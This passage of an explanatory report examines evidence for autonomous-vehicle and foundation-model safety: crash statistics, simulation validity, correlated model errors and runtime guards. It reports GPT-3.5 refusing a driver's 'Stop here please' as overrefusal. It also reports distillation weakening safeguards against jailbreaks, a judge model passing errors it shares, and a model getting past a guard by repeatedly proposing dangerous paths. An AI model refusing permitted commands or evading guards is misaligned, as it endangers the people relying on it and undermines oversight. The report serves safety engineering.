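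The Waymo figure counts vehicles in fatal crashes on roads other than freeways, so it should not be compared with the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which counts people killed on all roads. The comparable figure for human drivers, from the same study, is 4,895 vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This is about twice the national death rate, partly because a fatal collision between two cars counts twice.

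At that rate, human drivers would average about 1.1 fatal crashes over Waymo's 50 million miles, with a one-in-three chance of none. Waymo's clean record was therefore compatible with a fatal-crash rate well below the human rate, but also with one nearly three times as high. The comparison is imperfect because the human figures include motorcycles, whose riders die about 20 times as often per mile as the overall average, according to Kalra and Paddock.

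The larger record narrows the range, but Waymo doesn't publish fatal crashes separately and says it hasn't yet driven enough for a statistically significant comparison. It reports roughly three crashes with "serious injury or worse", a category that includes deaths, so at most about three were fatal, unless Waymo is still waiting for a police report on another. At a rate of 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about six in the same 271.3 million miles. The table gives the result for each possible count.

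| Waymo's fatal crashes | 95% upper bound per 100 million miles | Shown to be below the human rate of 2.2? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | Yes |
| 1 | 1.7 | Yes |
| 2 | 2.3 | Not quite |
| 3 | 2.9 | No |

The conclusion depends on one or two crashes, and the human rate comes from slightly different places and years. The large fall in serious injuries is a good reason to expect fewer deaths, but it isn't proof, because a machine's rare failures could be deadlier than a typical human mistake, for example if the machine failed to brake at all.

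### Ten thousand supervised hours

Smaller trials provide almost no statistical evidence about deaths. Wayve did more than 10,000 hours of supervised driving in its first 90 cities. At an average of 30 miles per hour, which is fast for city traffic, that is about 300,000 miles. At the 2013 rates, human drivers would cause about 0.003 deaths and 0.2 reported injuries over that distance.

If nobody died in the trial, the upper bound on the death rate would be one per 100,000 miles, more than 900 times the human rate. Even a system with 100 times the human death rate would have about a 72 percent chance of completing the trial without a death.

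Supervision weakens the evidence further, although developers can study each intervention and simulate what the car would have done without it. With enough interventions, they could estimate how often the system needed a human to step in. That estimate would be much more informative than an absence of deaths, but the company would have to record every intervention and decide fairly which ones mattered.

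### New software, new cities and freeways

The rule of three assumes that the failure rate stays the same for all n miles, but any software update could change it. Waymo combines all software releases in its main results, arguing that splitting the miles by version would leave too few for each and that recent driving dominates the total. More than four-fifths of its driverless miles date from after 2024. A combined record describes the fleet's overall effect well, but it could make a dangerous new release hard to detect.

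The time Waymo would need to assess a single release depends on the kind of harm. Its cars now drive more than 4 million miles a week. A new release would have to drive about 14 million miles without a serious crash, which would take less than four weeks, to show that its serious-crash rate was no worse than the human benchmark. Showing the same for fatal crashes would take about 136 million miles without one, or eight months, and Waymo would probably have changed the software again by then.

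It is harder to tell whether a release is worse than the one before it. At Waymo's current rate, its fleet has a serious crash about once every five months. If an update tripled that rate, the company might not notice for most of a year. It would detect a change much sooner by tracking minor injuries. The fleet has about 21 injury crashes in eight weeks, so a jump to 42 would stand out.

The same problem arises when Waymo enters a new city. By the end of March, Waymo had driven 5.4 million miles in Atlanta without a serious crash, while human drivers would be expected to have about 1.2 over the same distance. Human drivers would have had a 30 percent chance of doing equally well, so "100 percent fewer" serious crashes is weak evidence by itself. Waymo also had 86 percent fewer injury crashes there than the benchmark, and those crashes were common enough to support a firm conclusion.

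Freeways are a bigger change, since speeds are higher and the typical crashes are different. None of Waymo's published comparisons with human drivers cover freeways, so hundreds of millions of miles on city streets did not establish that the cars were safe on freeways. The cars have repeatedly entered closed freeway lanes, a hazard that those miles would not have revealed.

Waymo argues that its safety should carry over to new software and new areas because each good result builds confidence in the process it uses to approve them, as well as in the cars themselves. The argument is reasonable, but each approval provides only one more test of that process. If Waymo's five cities were a random sample and all had gone well, the 95 percent upper bound on the share of cities that would go badly would still be 45 percent. Waymo can strengthen its case by showing that a new city resembles the old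 ones in the ways that affect safety.

Evidence from before a change to the car or its use can still count as a starting point. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a system-safety mailing list, describes work that revisits Kalra and Paddock's problem to find how much a period of safe driving adds to the confidence engineers already had, including after such a change.

Suppose engineers think that a new release will cause either one death or 20 deaths per billion miles. It then drives 50 million miles without a death. Engineers who began 90 percent confident that the lower rate was correct should now be about 96 percent confident, while those who began at 50 percent should be only about 72 percent confident. Because these conclusions depend on the engineers' initial confidence as well as the mileage, the reasons for that confidence need as much scrutiny as the mileage does.

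### What simulation can add

Simulation can greatly reduce the amount of driving needed, because engineers don't have to wait for a dangerous situation to occur. For each kind of situation, the number of crashes per mile is the product of two quantities:

crashes per mile = encounters per mile × chance of a crash in each encounter

Suppose road data show that a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van once in every 100,000 miles. If the car avoids a collision in all 30,000 varied simulations of this event, then by the rule of three its chance of a crash is at most 1 in 10,000 encounters. Together, these figures give an upper bound of one such crash per billion miles. Establishing this bound by driving alone would take 3 billion miles without such a crash.

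But the result depends on the simulator's accuracy. Suppose that in one run out of 1,000, the simulated car stops in time when the real one would have hit the pedestrian, perhaps because the simulator gives wet roads too much grip. The real chance of a crash could then be 1 in 1,000, ten times the calculated limit. Running another million simulations would not help, because they would contain the same error.

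Developers have to test a simulator against reality before relying on its results. They can stage an event on a test track, recreate it in simulation, and check that the car detects the same objects, brakes at the same moment and stops in the same place. Waabi uses these paired tests. Its chief executive, Raquel Urtasun, told Axios that its simulator had a "realism score" of 99.7 percent. She also said that developers should have to prove a simulator's realism before regulators use simulated driving tests to approve vehicles.

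That score measures how closely the car's driving in simulation matches its driving in reality, so the remaining 0.3 percent is not necessarily the share of runs with the wrong outcome. A safety claim depends more on how often the simulator misses a crash. By the rule of three, a developer would need about 30,000 paired tests without a missed crash to show that the simulator misses one in no more than 1 run in 10,000. The developer could reduce that number by testing the simulator's parts separately, such as its model of tire grip, but would then have to show that the parts work correctly together.

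The tests must also cover the conditions in which the developer wants to rely on the simulator. Close agreement between the simulator and reality in dry daylight is weak evidence that they will agree in snow at night. For events that nobody can stage safely, such as a tornado, a developer can check some of the physics and sensor effects but not the whole scene.

Choosing realistic scenarios is a separate difficulty. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own system in place of the human drivers. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence that the system avoids the mistakes that now cause fatal crashes. But human crashes include no mistakes that only a machine would make, such as driving away from a stopped school bus to make room for it.

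Koopman objects in Axios that even the best simulators can't anticipate every random hazard. Engineers can add up the risks of the situations they have simulated, but the total leaves out the ones they haven't thought of. They can estimate how common those are only by driving on real roads and recording what surprises them. A million miles without a surprise would show only that surprises occur no more than about three times in a million miles.

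## Whether safety evidence about a base model carries over to products built on it

A company that builds a product on Gemini, GPT or Claude starts with a model that somebody else has already tested. Some of those test results carry over to the product, but most describe the model in general, and later changes to the model can make them out of date. The company therefore needs new evidence for more than just the parts it added.

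### Upstream and downstream safety work

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) divides AI safety work between the people who train a base model and the people who build it into a product. Upstream developers test the model for capabilities such as helping someone make a biological weapon or evading human control, and add safeguards. Downstream engineers start from the ways a particular product could hurt people where it will operate.

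A company might sell the same humanoid robot to a care home and a factory. In the care home, it works close to frail people whose movements are hard to predict, so engineers might limit the force it can use. In the factory, the people most at risk are probably maintenance workers, who need to be able to switch off its autonomy before they approach. The safety evidence about the robot's base model is the same in both places, but it doesn't show which of these protections the robot needs.

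Downstream engineers may also aim for no more than one dangerous failure in a million operations, while upstream tests sometimes find success rates in the tens of percent for "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. McDermid and colleagues point out that even such high rates may be acceptable in some uses. A model that receives only readings from a sealed machine may never encounter a jailbreak, but one that takes spoken orders from strangers might encounter many.

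Downstream engineers can still use upstream research to decide what to look for. If a model is known to perform poorly when its surroundings differ from its training data, a carmaker moving from France to Germany can ask whether the road signs differ, whether similar signs mean the same thing, and whether they are large enough for the car to detect from the same distance. The carmaker has to answer these questions itself.

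### What a deployer cannot see or control

A carmaker that orders a purpose-built pedestrian detector can require its supplier to document where the training images came from, why it chose its design and how it tested the result. A carmaker that uses a closed general-purpose model has no control over the training data or design and little access to technical details, according to *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026), a study by the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover.

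Missing design details make it harder to analyze failures. *HySAFE-AI* (Pitale, Frtunikj and colleagues, 2025), a paper from NVIDIA, treats access to a model's architecture as a precondition for its safety analysis. It scores each possible failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the three scores. In its example, imaginary obstacles and pedestrians score 9 × 6 × 3, or 162. If engineers have compressed the relevant component by storing its numbers less precisely, the score rises to 9 × 7 × 4, or 252. These scores are expert judgments, but a carmaker that doesn't know whether its provider has compressed the model can't tell which one applies.

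The model may also change after the carmaker has tested it. *AI Assurance* (2026) warns that providers don't always announce updates and that they retire models within 12 to 18 months of general release, while a car may stay on the road for more than a decade. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that the model named in a product's compliance documents may not be the one its users receive.

Such changes are hard to confirm from outside. In a small manual test for *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a database function written with Claude Sonnet 4 passed every check one day and failed a security check the next. The researchers suspected an unannounced change to the service. But language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so a single failure doesn't prove that the service changed.

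A company can avoid unannounced updates by downloading an open-weight model and keeping a fixed copy. Waymo's distilled model also runs on board the car, so a provider can't replace it overnight. Neither arrangement lets a buyer inspect training data that the developer has kept private.

### The case for reusing evidence

Sharing a model could make products safer, because many companies can pool their tests. Suppose that 100 hospitals use the same model to read drug names from handwritten charts, and each checks 1,000 readings without finding an error. By the rule of three, each hospital could claim an error rate of at most 3 in 1,000 from its own test. If the task is the same everywhere, the pooled record of 100,000 readings supports a limit of 3 in 100,000, which few hospitals could establish alone.

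The benefits continue after deployment. If one hospital discovers that the model confuses two drug names, the developer can correct the error for all 100 hospitals. If they used 100 different models, each hospital would have to find its own model's faults. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, conclude that relying on one algorithm for decisions in fields such as hiring, lending and medicine is less of a problem than critics have supposed. They find that the remaining objections have some force but aren't decisive.

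Pooling works only if the hospitals are doing the same thing. A hospital that scans its charts at a lower resolution, or writes a different prompt, can't assume that the other 99 hospitals' results apply to it. Faults also spread as easily as corrections, which is why the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes widely used models as single points of failure. A correction for one product can also harm another. For example, an update that makes a chatbot more cautious about medical questions might make a hospital assistant refuse to read out a dose.

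### Components developed out of context

Engineers already have a way to reuse safety evidence when a supplier doesn't know which vehicle its part will go into. ISO 26262, the main standard for failures in car electronics, calls such a part a "safety element out of context". ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without a failure, has a similar procedure. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions* (2024) applies the ISO 21448 procedure to path-planning software for cars.

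The supplier assumes how a carmaker will use the component, and from this works out which weaknesses matter and how often each may occur. It documents the assumptions, the weaknesses and the conditions that trigger them. The carmaker must then show that the assumptions hold in its own vehicle.

For example, a supplier might assume that its path planner will receive the position of every obstacle to within 20 centimeters. If the carmaker's sensors are accurate only to within 50 centimeters in heavy rain, the supplier's safety evidence doesn't cover heavy rain. The carmaker could buy better sensors, gather new evidence or keep the car off the road in such weather.

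This procedure can be difficult even for simple hardware. McDermid and colleagues describe an electric motor that a carmaker might install at each wheel, only on the rear axle, or in several other ways. If a motor at one wheel cuts out, the car could pull to one side, while the failure of a motor driving a whole axle would affect both wheels. Analyzing every possible layout is more complicated than analyzing one real car.

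The developer of a general-purpose model would face far more possibilities. It could usefully guarantee a fixed version, a maximum response time and a list of supported languages. But it would struggle to state how often the model misunderstands an instruction, because that depends on the deployer's prompt and on what users say. It could tell deployers to verify every output, but that would leave them with nearly all the safety work. It could state narrower assumptions for a particular use, but then it would no longer be working out of context.

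The procedure suits domain foundation models better. A supplier such as Wayve knows that its model will drive a vehicle, so it can specify the cameras, speeds and types of road its evidence covers, and the carmaker can check each of these.

### Four models and thirty spoken commands

Feakins and colleagues tested general-purpose models on a driving task using Talk2Drive, an open-source system that lets people control a car by voice. The speech recognizer Whisper transcribes the driver's words, a language model interprets them, and the system turns the model's output into a command for the vehicle.

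The researchers tested four language models on the same 30 commands, ten each for highways, intersections and parking. Someone spoke each command into a laptop, and the researchers recorded the delay and compared each model's choice with that of a simple program that looks for keywords.

| Model | Average delay | Longest delay | Agreement with keyword program |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 seconds | 4.6 seconds | 17 of 30 (57%) |
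| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 seconds | 4.5 seconds | 21 of 30 (70%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 seconds | 5.2 seconds | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.5 seconds for the language model alone | 105 seconds | 19 of 30 (63%) |

At 30 miles per hour, a car travels about 80 feet in 1.8 seconds and seven-eighths of a mile in 105 seconds. The researchers also tried Gemini 3 Pro Preview but gave up because it was too slow. The longest delay matters more than the average because a driver who says "stop" can't know whether this response will be the slow one. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released newer models, and a model running in the car could be faster, so these delays are not permanent.

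The agreement rates measure how often the models matched the keyword program, not how often they were right. For "Please speed up", the program chose a change to the left lane. All four models did the same, which counted as agreement, although adjusting the speed would have been the more obvious response. For "The front vehicle is weird", the program moved the car to the right. GPT-5.2 adjusted the speed instead, which counted as a disagreement but may have been safer. With only 30 commands, the difference between 17 and 21 agreements could easily be due to chance.

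Speech recognition also introduced errors. In the Gemini run, it transcribed "Wait until the opposite vehicle passes" as "you", and Gemini still told the car to stop. In the GPT-5.2 run, it transcribed a request to leave a parking lot easily after an event in Welsh, and the model still chose the exit. Both answers happened to be right, but the models acted on garbled input when they could have asked the driver to repeat the command. Because the transcripts differed between runs, the experiment doesn't cleanly compare the language models.

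When the driver said "Stop here please" at an intersection, GPT-3.5 Turbo replied, "Sorry, I cannot assist with that request." The other three models generated a command to stop the car.

Feakins and colleagues consider this overrefusal. Developers train models to decline requests that might be harmful, and a model sometimes declines a harmless one too. In a chat window, an unnecessary refusal is annoying but rarely dangerous, so a developer may reasonably accept a few to get fewer harmful answers. But if the model refuses to stop a moving car, the car keeps going, so the tendency to refuse that made the base model safer is a hazard in the car.

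Talk2Drive's designers would need to decide what the car should do after a refusal in each situation. They couldn't treat every refusal as an order to stop, because stopping in a freeway lane is dangerous too. A test of how the base model handles harmful requests wouldn't reveal this problem, since refusals normally count as successes in such a test.

One refusal by an old model doesn't show how often such refusals happen, or even prove that safety training caused this one. The researchers present it as evidence that the failure is possible, which still gives engineers a reason to test for it.

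### How adaptation changes tested behavior

The developer's tests apply to the model it released, but most companies fine-tune, distill or compress that model before putting it into a car or a medical device. Each of these steps can unintentionally change how the model behaves.

*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared medically fine-tuned models with their base models and found no significant overall improvement in safety. UltraMedical became consistently safer, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe became less safe. The effect on MedGemma depended on its size. The researchers think that training a model to follow medical instructions may weaken its earlier training to refuse dangerous ones. A hospital therefore can't assume that a model with more medical knowledge is also safer.

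Measuring how fine-tuning changes a model's safety can be hard. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, found that the apparent effect of fine-tuning depended on which safety benchmark they used and which program judged the answers. Some fine-tuned models responded to dangerous prompts with incoherent text, which automated judges couldn't rate reliably. A company that ran a single benchmark before and after fine-tuning might draw the wrong conclusion.

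Distillation can weaken safeguards even when the training examples are harmless. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that the share of harmful requests that succeeded against one small Gemma model rose by 35 percentage points after it learned from a larger one. The size of the change depended partly on whether the training examples included the formatting that marks the turns of a chat, which few engineers would consider a safety decision.

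These experiments mostly measured whether a model refuses harmful requests, which is not what makes a car safe. A version of GPT-3.5 that refused less might even have obeyed "Stop here please". But if distillation can change refusals this much, engineers have no reason to assume that it leaves a model's other behavior unchanged.

A student model can also learn its teacher's mistakes. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) found that students picked up their teachers' wrong answers disproportionately, and more so when training relied more heavily on the teacher. The researchers recommend studying the teacher's errors before using distillation where safety matters. Waymo says that distillation retains its large model's superior performance. It can assess the student's safety without relying on that claim, because it can test the student directly and its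 crash record comes from cars that run the student.

### Programs that fail together

Engineers often guard against failures by having a second system check the first or take over from it. The benefit depends on how often both fail at once:

chance that both fail = chance that A fails × chance that B fails when A has failed

If systems A and B each fail once in 1,000 uses and their failures are independent, both fail at once in one use in a million. If B fails in half of the uses in which A fails, both fail in one use in 2,000. Engineers call the source of such shared failures a common cause.

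Errors with a common cause matter less for separate products than for systems that check each other. If 100 clinics use equally error-prone models, the average number of mistakes is the same whether or not the clinics share a model, although a shared model may make many of its mistakes on the same day. But when one model checks for another's mistakes, shared errors increase the harm because more mistakes go undetected.

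*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the classic test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities worked separately to write 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. They all used the same specification, and each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests. The researchers then ran every version on a million more tests.

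Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99 percent of the time. But at least two programs failed on each of 1,255 tests, about ten times as many tests as their individual failure rates would predict if the failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed.

The students had found the same parts of the problem difficult, though they hadn't copied from one another. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because a computer rounds its numbers. Knight and Leveson cautioned that they had tested only one small program, and that using several versions might still help. Their result shows that engineers can't simply multiply the versions' failure rates together.

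More testing can't easily confirm that assumption. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, at the very low failure rates required of life-critical software, experiments can't establish that separately written programs fail independently.

AI coding agents make similar mistakes. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 AI-written programs in three programming languages. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with 115 expected by chance. Many made the same mistake of calculating the circle that passes through three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

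Majority votes among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of that improvement came from outvoting one bad program, which failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average for single programs would have been about 173. Voting can remove one program's unusual mistakes, but not mistakes that most of the programs share.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured how much of the benefit of voting is lost when programs fail together. They had 12 models write programs for 224 problems. On average, 88 percent of the programs that passed a basic check were fully correct. Votes among five programs raised this to 91 percent, which was 44 percent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, voting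 achieved only 24 percent of that improvement. Failures also overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. If the same is true of driving, a second model would help least in unusual situations, where help is most needed.

### Correlated errors between language models

Language models share mistakes in other tasks too. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the multiple-choice answers of 71 models. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second set of questions, answered by 349 models, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent at random. Models made more similar errors if they came from the same company or had the same architecture, and so did accurate models from different companies.

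More recent studies have found similar patterns. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. For 98 percent of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer. Shared errors only partly explain the vote's lower score, because the vote also counted weak and strong models equally. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

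Buying models from different companies may provide less protection than it seems to. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that, in simulated financial markets, two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak models from the same company.

The evidence on whether better models are more alike is mixed. Nogueira and colleagues found that when models wrote code, the stronger ones overlapped less in which tests they failed than the weaker ones did. This could be consistent with the result from Kim and colleagues, because Nogueira's group measured whether programs failed on the same inputs, while Kim's measured whether two wrong answers matched. An engineer who wants two models to check each other would have to measure how often they fail together on the actual task, which none of these studies did for driving.

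### One foundation model as driver, simulator and critic

Waymo's Driver, Simulator and Critic share one foundation model. McDermid and colleagues warn that when one AI guards another, both are prone to fail in the same way unless the guard is a different model trained on different data. Adapting one base model in two ways may not make the guard different enough, because both versions could keep the base model's limitations.

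If the shared model were bad at recognizing a rope strung across a road, the Driver might plan a path through it. The Simulator might never generate such a rope, so the Driver would get no practice avoiding one. The Critic might review a recording of the car hitting the rope and detect only an odd jolt on an empty road. All three systems would treat the path as clear, but their agreement would add almost nothing to the evidence because they share the same weakness.

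Language models show a similar bias when they grade one another. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked their wrong answers as correct when it would have made the same mistakes. The effect was often larger for models from the same company. Waymo's Critic grades driving using sensor data, so it may be much less vulnerable to this bias, but the study is a reason to test its independence.

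Waymo relies on a strong Critic to evaluate the Driver, so that the Driver does not evaluate itself. It tunes the Critic to catch uncomfortable braking as well as unsafe or illegal maneuvers, and supplements it with human judgment and feedback from riders and local communities. Waymo argues that driving without a human driver exposes situations that simulations "might unconsciously smooth over".

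A better Critic will catch more of the Driver's mistakes, but the extra training may not remove a weakness in the model they share. The human reviewers are more independent, as long as they also look at recordings the Critic didn't select. The best protection comes from events that don't depend on the model, such as a collision, a rider's complaint or a police citation. Austin's school district, for example, didn't need Waymo's software to recognize and document that the company's cars were passing stopped buses.

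Waymo could use such reports to test the Critic. It could count how many of the dangerous incidents reported by outsiders had already been flagged by the Critic in the driving logs. If the Critic had flagged 95 of 100, Waymo would have good evidence that the Critic can catch the Driver's mistakes, at least those visible to people nearby. If it had flagged only 50, the shared model would be one of the first places to look for the cause. Waymo's published accounts of its AI don't include this figure.

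## Whether independent checks can make an unassured model safe to use

If nobody can show that a large model drives safely, a company might still be able to use it by checking each action before the car carries it out. The model proposes an action, and a much simpler program, the runtime guard, either permits it or substitutes a safe one. Engineers then need strong evidence only for the guard and the safe alternative. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that a system can then use a powerful model that nobody has fully verified without every safety claim depending on it. The company could also switch to a newer model and keep the same safety argument.

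Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a drone that is safe as long as it stays inside a permitted block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can track the drone's position, and a conventional guidance system can turn it back at the boundary. Neither system needs information about the AI's planned actions. A car is harder to guard because its safety depends on the positions of other road users.

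### A guard that checks following distance

Mobileye's safety rules include a formula for how far a car must stay behind the one in front. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, start from a bad case. The front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can, and the rear car keeps accelerating until it reacts. The smallest safe gap is:

gap = distance while reacting + rear car's braking distance − front car's braking distance

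gap = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − u²/2B

Here v and u are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the reaction time, and a is the rear car's greatest acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at a rate of at least b, and the front car at no more than B. If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero.

Suppose both cars are traveling at 25 meters per second (56 miles per hour) and the rear car takes half a second to react. If it accelerates at 2.9 m/s² during that time, it covers 12.9 meters and reaches 26.5 meters per second before it brakes. Braking at 5.9 m/s², it needs another 59.5 meters to stop. The front car, braking at 9.8 m/s², stops in 31.9 meters.

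12.9 + 59.5 − 31.9 = 40.5 meters

If the model proposes following at 45 meters, the guard permits it. If the gap falls below 40.5 meters, the guard takes over and brakes until the gap is safe again. The car must cross that limit before it can hit the one in front, and at the limit it still has just enough room to react and stop. This holds however bad the model's proposals are, provided the numbers in the formula are right.

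Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found that even this small formula can fail when the rear car has better brakes. Suppose the rear car is going 30 meters per second and brakes at 9 m/s², while the front car is going 20 and brakes at 4. Both need 50 meters to stop, so if the rear car reacts instantly, the formula gives a safe gap of zero. But the rear car gains 10 meters on the front car before their speeds match, so with a smaller gap it would hit the front car while both were still moving. Koopman and colleagues found the error and corrected it on paper. This is a good argument for simple guards, because nobody can examine a network with billions of parameters this way.

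The numbers that go into the formula are a bigger problem. The table changes one assumption at a time in the 40.5-meter example.

| Change to the example | Gap needed |
|---|---|
| None | 40.5 m |
| The front car stops instantly | 72 m |
| The rear car takes 1.5 seconds to react | 82 m |
| The rear car can brake at only 2.9 m/s² | 100 m |
| The rear car is on ice and can brake at only 0.5 m/s² | 695 m |

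A guard that assumed dry pavement would fail on ice, but always allowing for ice would make it useless on a dry freeway. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that their proof no longer holds if the front car brakes harder than assumed, and they want regulators to set reasonable values for such assumptions. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) adds that no rule can guarantee future safety without some assumptions about how other vehicles behave.

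### Automatic emergency braking

Many cars already have a guard of this kind in automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes when a collision ahead is imminent. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Models are Central to AI Assurance* that engineers can provide strong assurance for it because it can use a simple sensor, such as radar, and control rules derived from vehicle physics. But such assurance is feasible only under narrow conditions, such as "forward collisions on highways at less than 80 mph".

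Automatic emergency braking prevents many crashes when a person is driving. Research by carmakers and NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, summarized in the agency's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety*, links it to 49 percent fewer front-to-rear crashes. MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* (2025) reports only a 9 percent reduction in frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people not in motor vehicles. Preventing about half of one type of crash is a large benefit in an ordinary car, but it isn't enough to support a driverless car's safety case.

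These results partly reflect a low standard. According to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), a system could satisfy the industry's voluntary commitment by slowing a car by 5 miles per hour in tests at 12 and 25 miles per hour. A coming federal rule requires systems that prevent collisions with other vehicles at up to 62 miles per hour. In November 2026, NHTSA proposed delaying that rule from 2029 to 2031. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* explains that current systems still have trouble at high speed and in low light. Bloomfield and Rushby argue only that engineers could assure such a system, not that carmakers already have.

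A more sensitive guard would prevent more crashes but also brake more often for no reason. If a guard checked the road ten times a second and raised a false alarm once in a million checks, one car would brake needlessly about every 28 hours of driving. A fleet of 4,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would do so 1,440 times a day.

It is unclear how dangerous that would be. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that the regulator ended its investigation because the demonstrated hazard was low. But those cars had drivers who could press the accelerator.

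### What the guard can see

A distance check works only if the guard has the positions of the other vehicles. Bloomfield and Rushby call a system "assuredly guarded" if its guard doesn't rely on AI, as with the drone. Most guards for self-driving cars do rely on it, because only learned perception can currently supply a detailed picture of pedestrians, signs and lanes. Even a perfect check will approve a path through a pedestrian the perception system has missed.

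In 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona killed a pedestrian whom its sensors had been detecting for more than five seconds. The software classified the victim as a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a bicycle, and never correctly predicted where the victim was heading. If a guard had checked the car's path against the same software's output, that output would not have shown a pedestrian crossing the road.

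Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove that no guard can fully overcome this limit. Suppose a dry road and a road with black ice look identical to the guard, and normal speed is safe only on the dry one. If the guard permits normal speed on 99 percent of dry roads, it will also permit normal speed on 99 percent of icy ones. The only ways to avoid this are to slow the car on dry roads too or to add a sensor that detects ice.

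Wan and colleagues also show how a model can get past a guard simply by trying again. Suppose a guard wrongly accepts 5 percent of dangerous proposals, and a model offers ten dangerous paths in turn until the guard accepts one. If the guard's errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one is:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

With 50 attempts, it is 92 percent. Planners commonly generate several options, so this can happen without any intent to deceive. To prevent it, the guard can compute a complete set of safe actions in advance and let the model choose only from that set. If the set contains no unsafe action, the number of attempts doesn't matter. The model must also be unable to bypass the guard, and engineers must separately establish that the fallback is safe. Under these conditions, the limit on the risk is the same whichever model proposes the actions.

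### Safe alternatives and social rules

The fallback is easy to choose for a factory robot that can simply stop. But a car that stops in a freeway lane may be hit from behind, and one that stops beside a burning vehicle is still in danger. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) notes that the safety checks around foundation models typically have neither a certified region of safe operation nor a verified fallback.

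Experiments can make the fallback look easier than it is. In *Causal Scene Narration* (2026), a guard in a driving simulator can hand control from a learned model to a rule-based planner. The simulator gives that planner the true positions of all other road users, information that no planner on a real road would have.

Many dangerous actions also stay within physical limits. Waymo's cars have driven past stopped school buses and into closed freeway lanes without hitting anything, and a following-distance check would have allowed both. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that existing guards focus mainly on collisions, the drivable area and local maneuvers.

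Engineers can add legal rules to a guard. Bloomfield and Rushby mention REDriver, which checks a car's planned path against Chinese traffic laws. It is easy to write a rule that a car must stay stopped while a school bus's red lights are flashing, but to apply it, the guard has to recognize the bus and its lights, which requires much the same learned perception as the driving model uses. The guard also has to recognize exceptions, such as a police officer waving the car through a red light.

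### Waymo's validation layer

Waymo's validation layer covers more than a distance check because it also tests each path against traffic laws. Waymo describes the layer as independent, but it is AI-based and relies on the same sensor fusion encoder as the rest of the system. If the encoder misses a cone, the layer may approve a path through the cone.

Waymo therefore can't rely on its guard being simple enough for engineers to understand completely. It needs evidence of how well the guard works, much as it does for the Driver. Suppose the Driver proposes a dangerous path once in 100,000 miles and the guard stops 99 percent of such paths. A dangerous path would then reach the controls once in 10 million miles. By the rule of three, Waymo would need to see the guard stop about 300 dangerous paths without a miss to show with 95 percent confidence that it misses no more than 1 percent.

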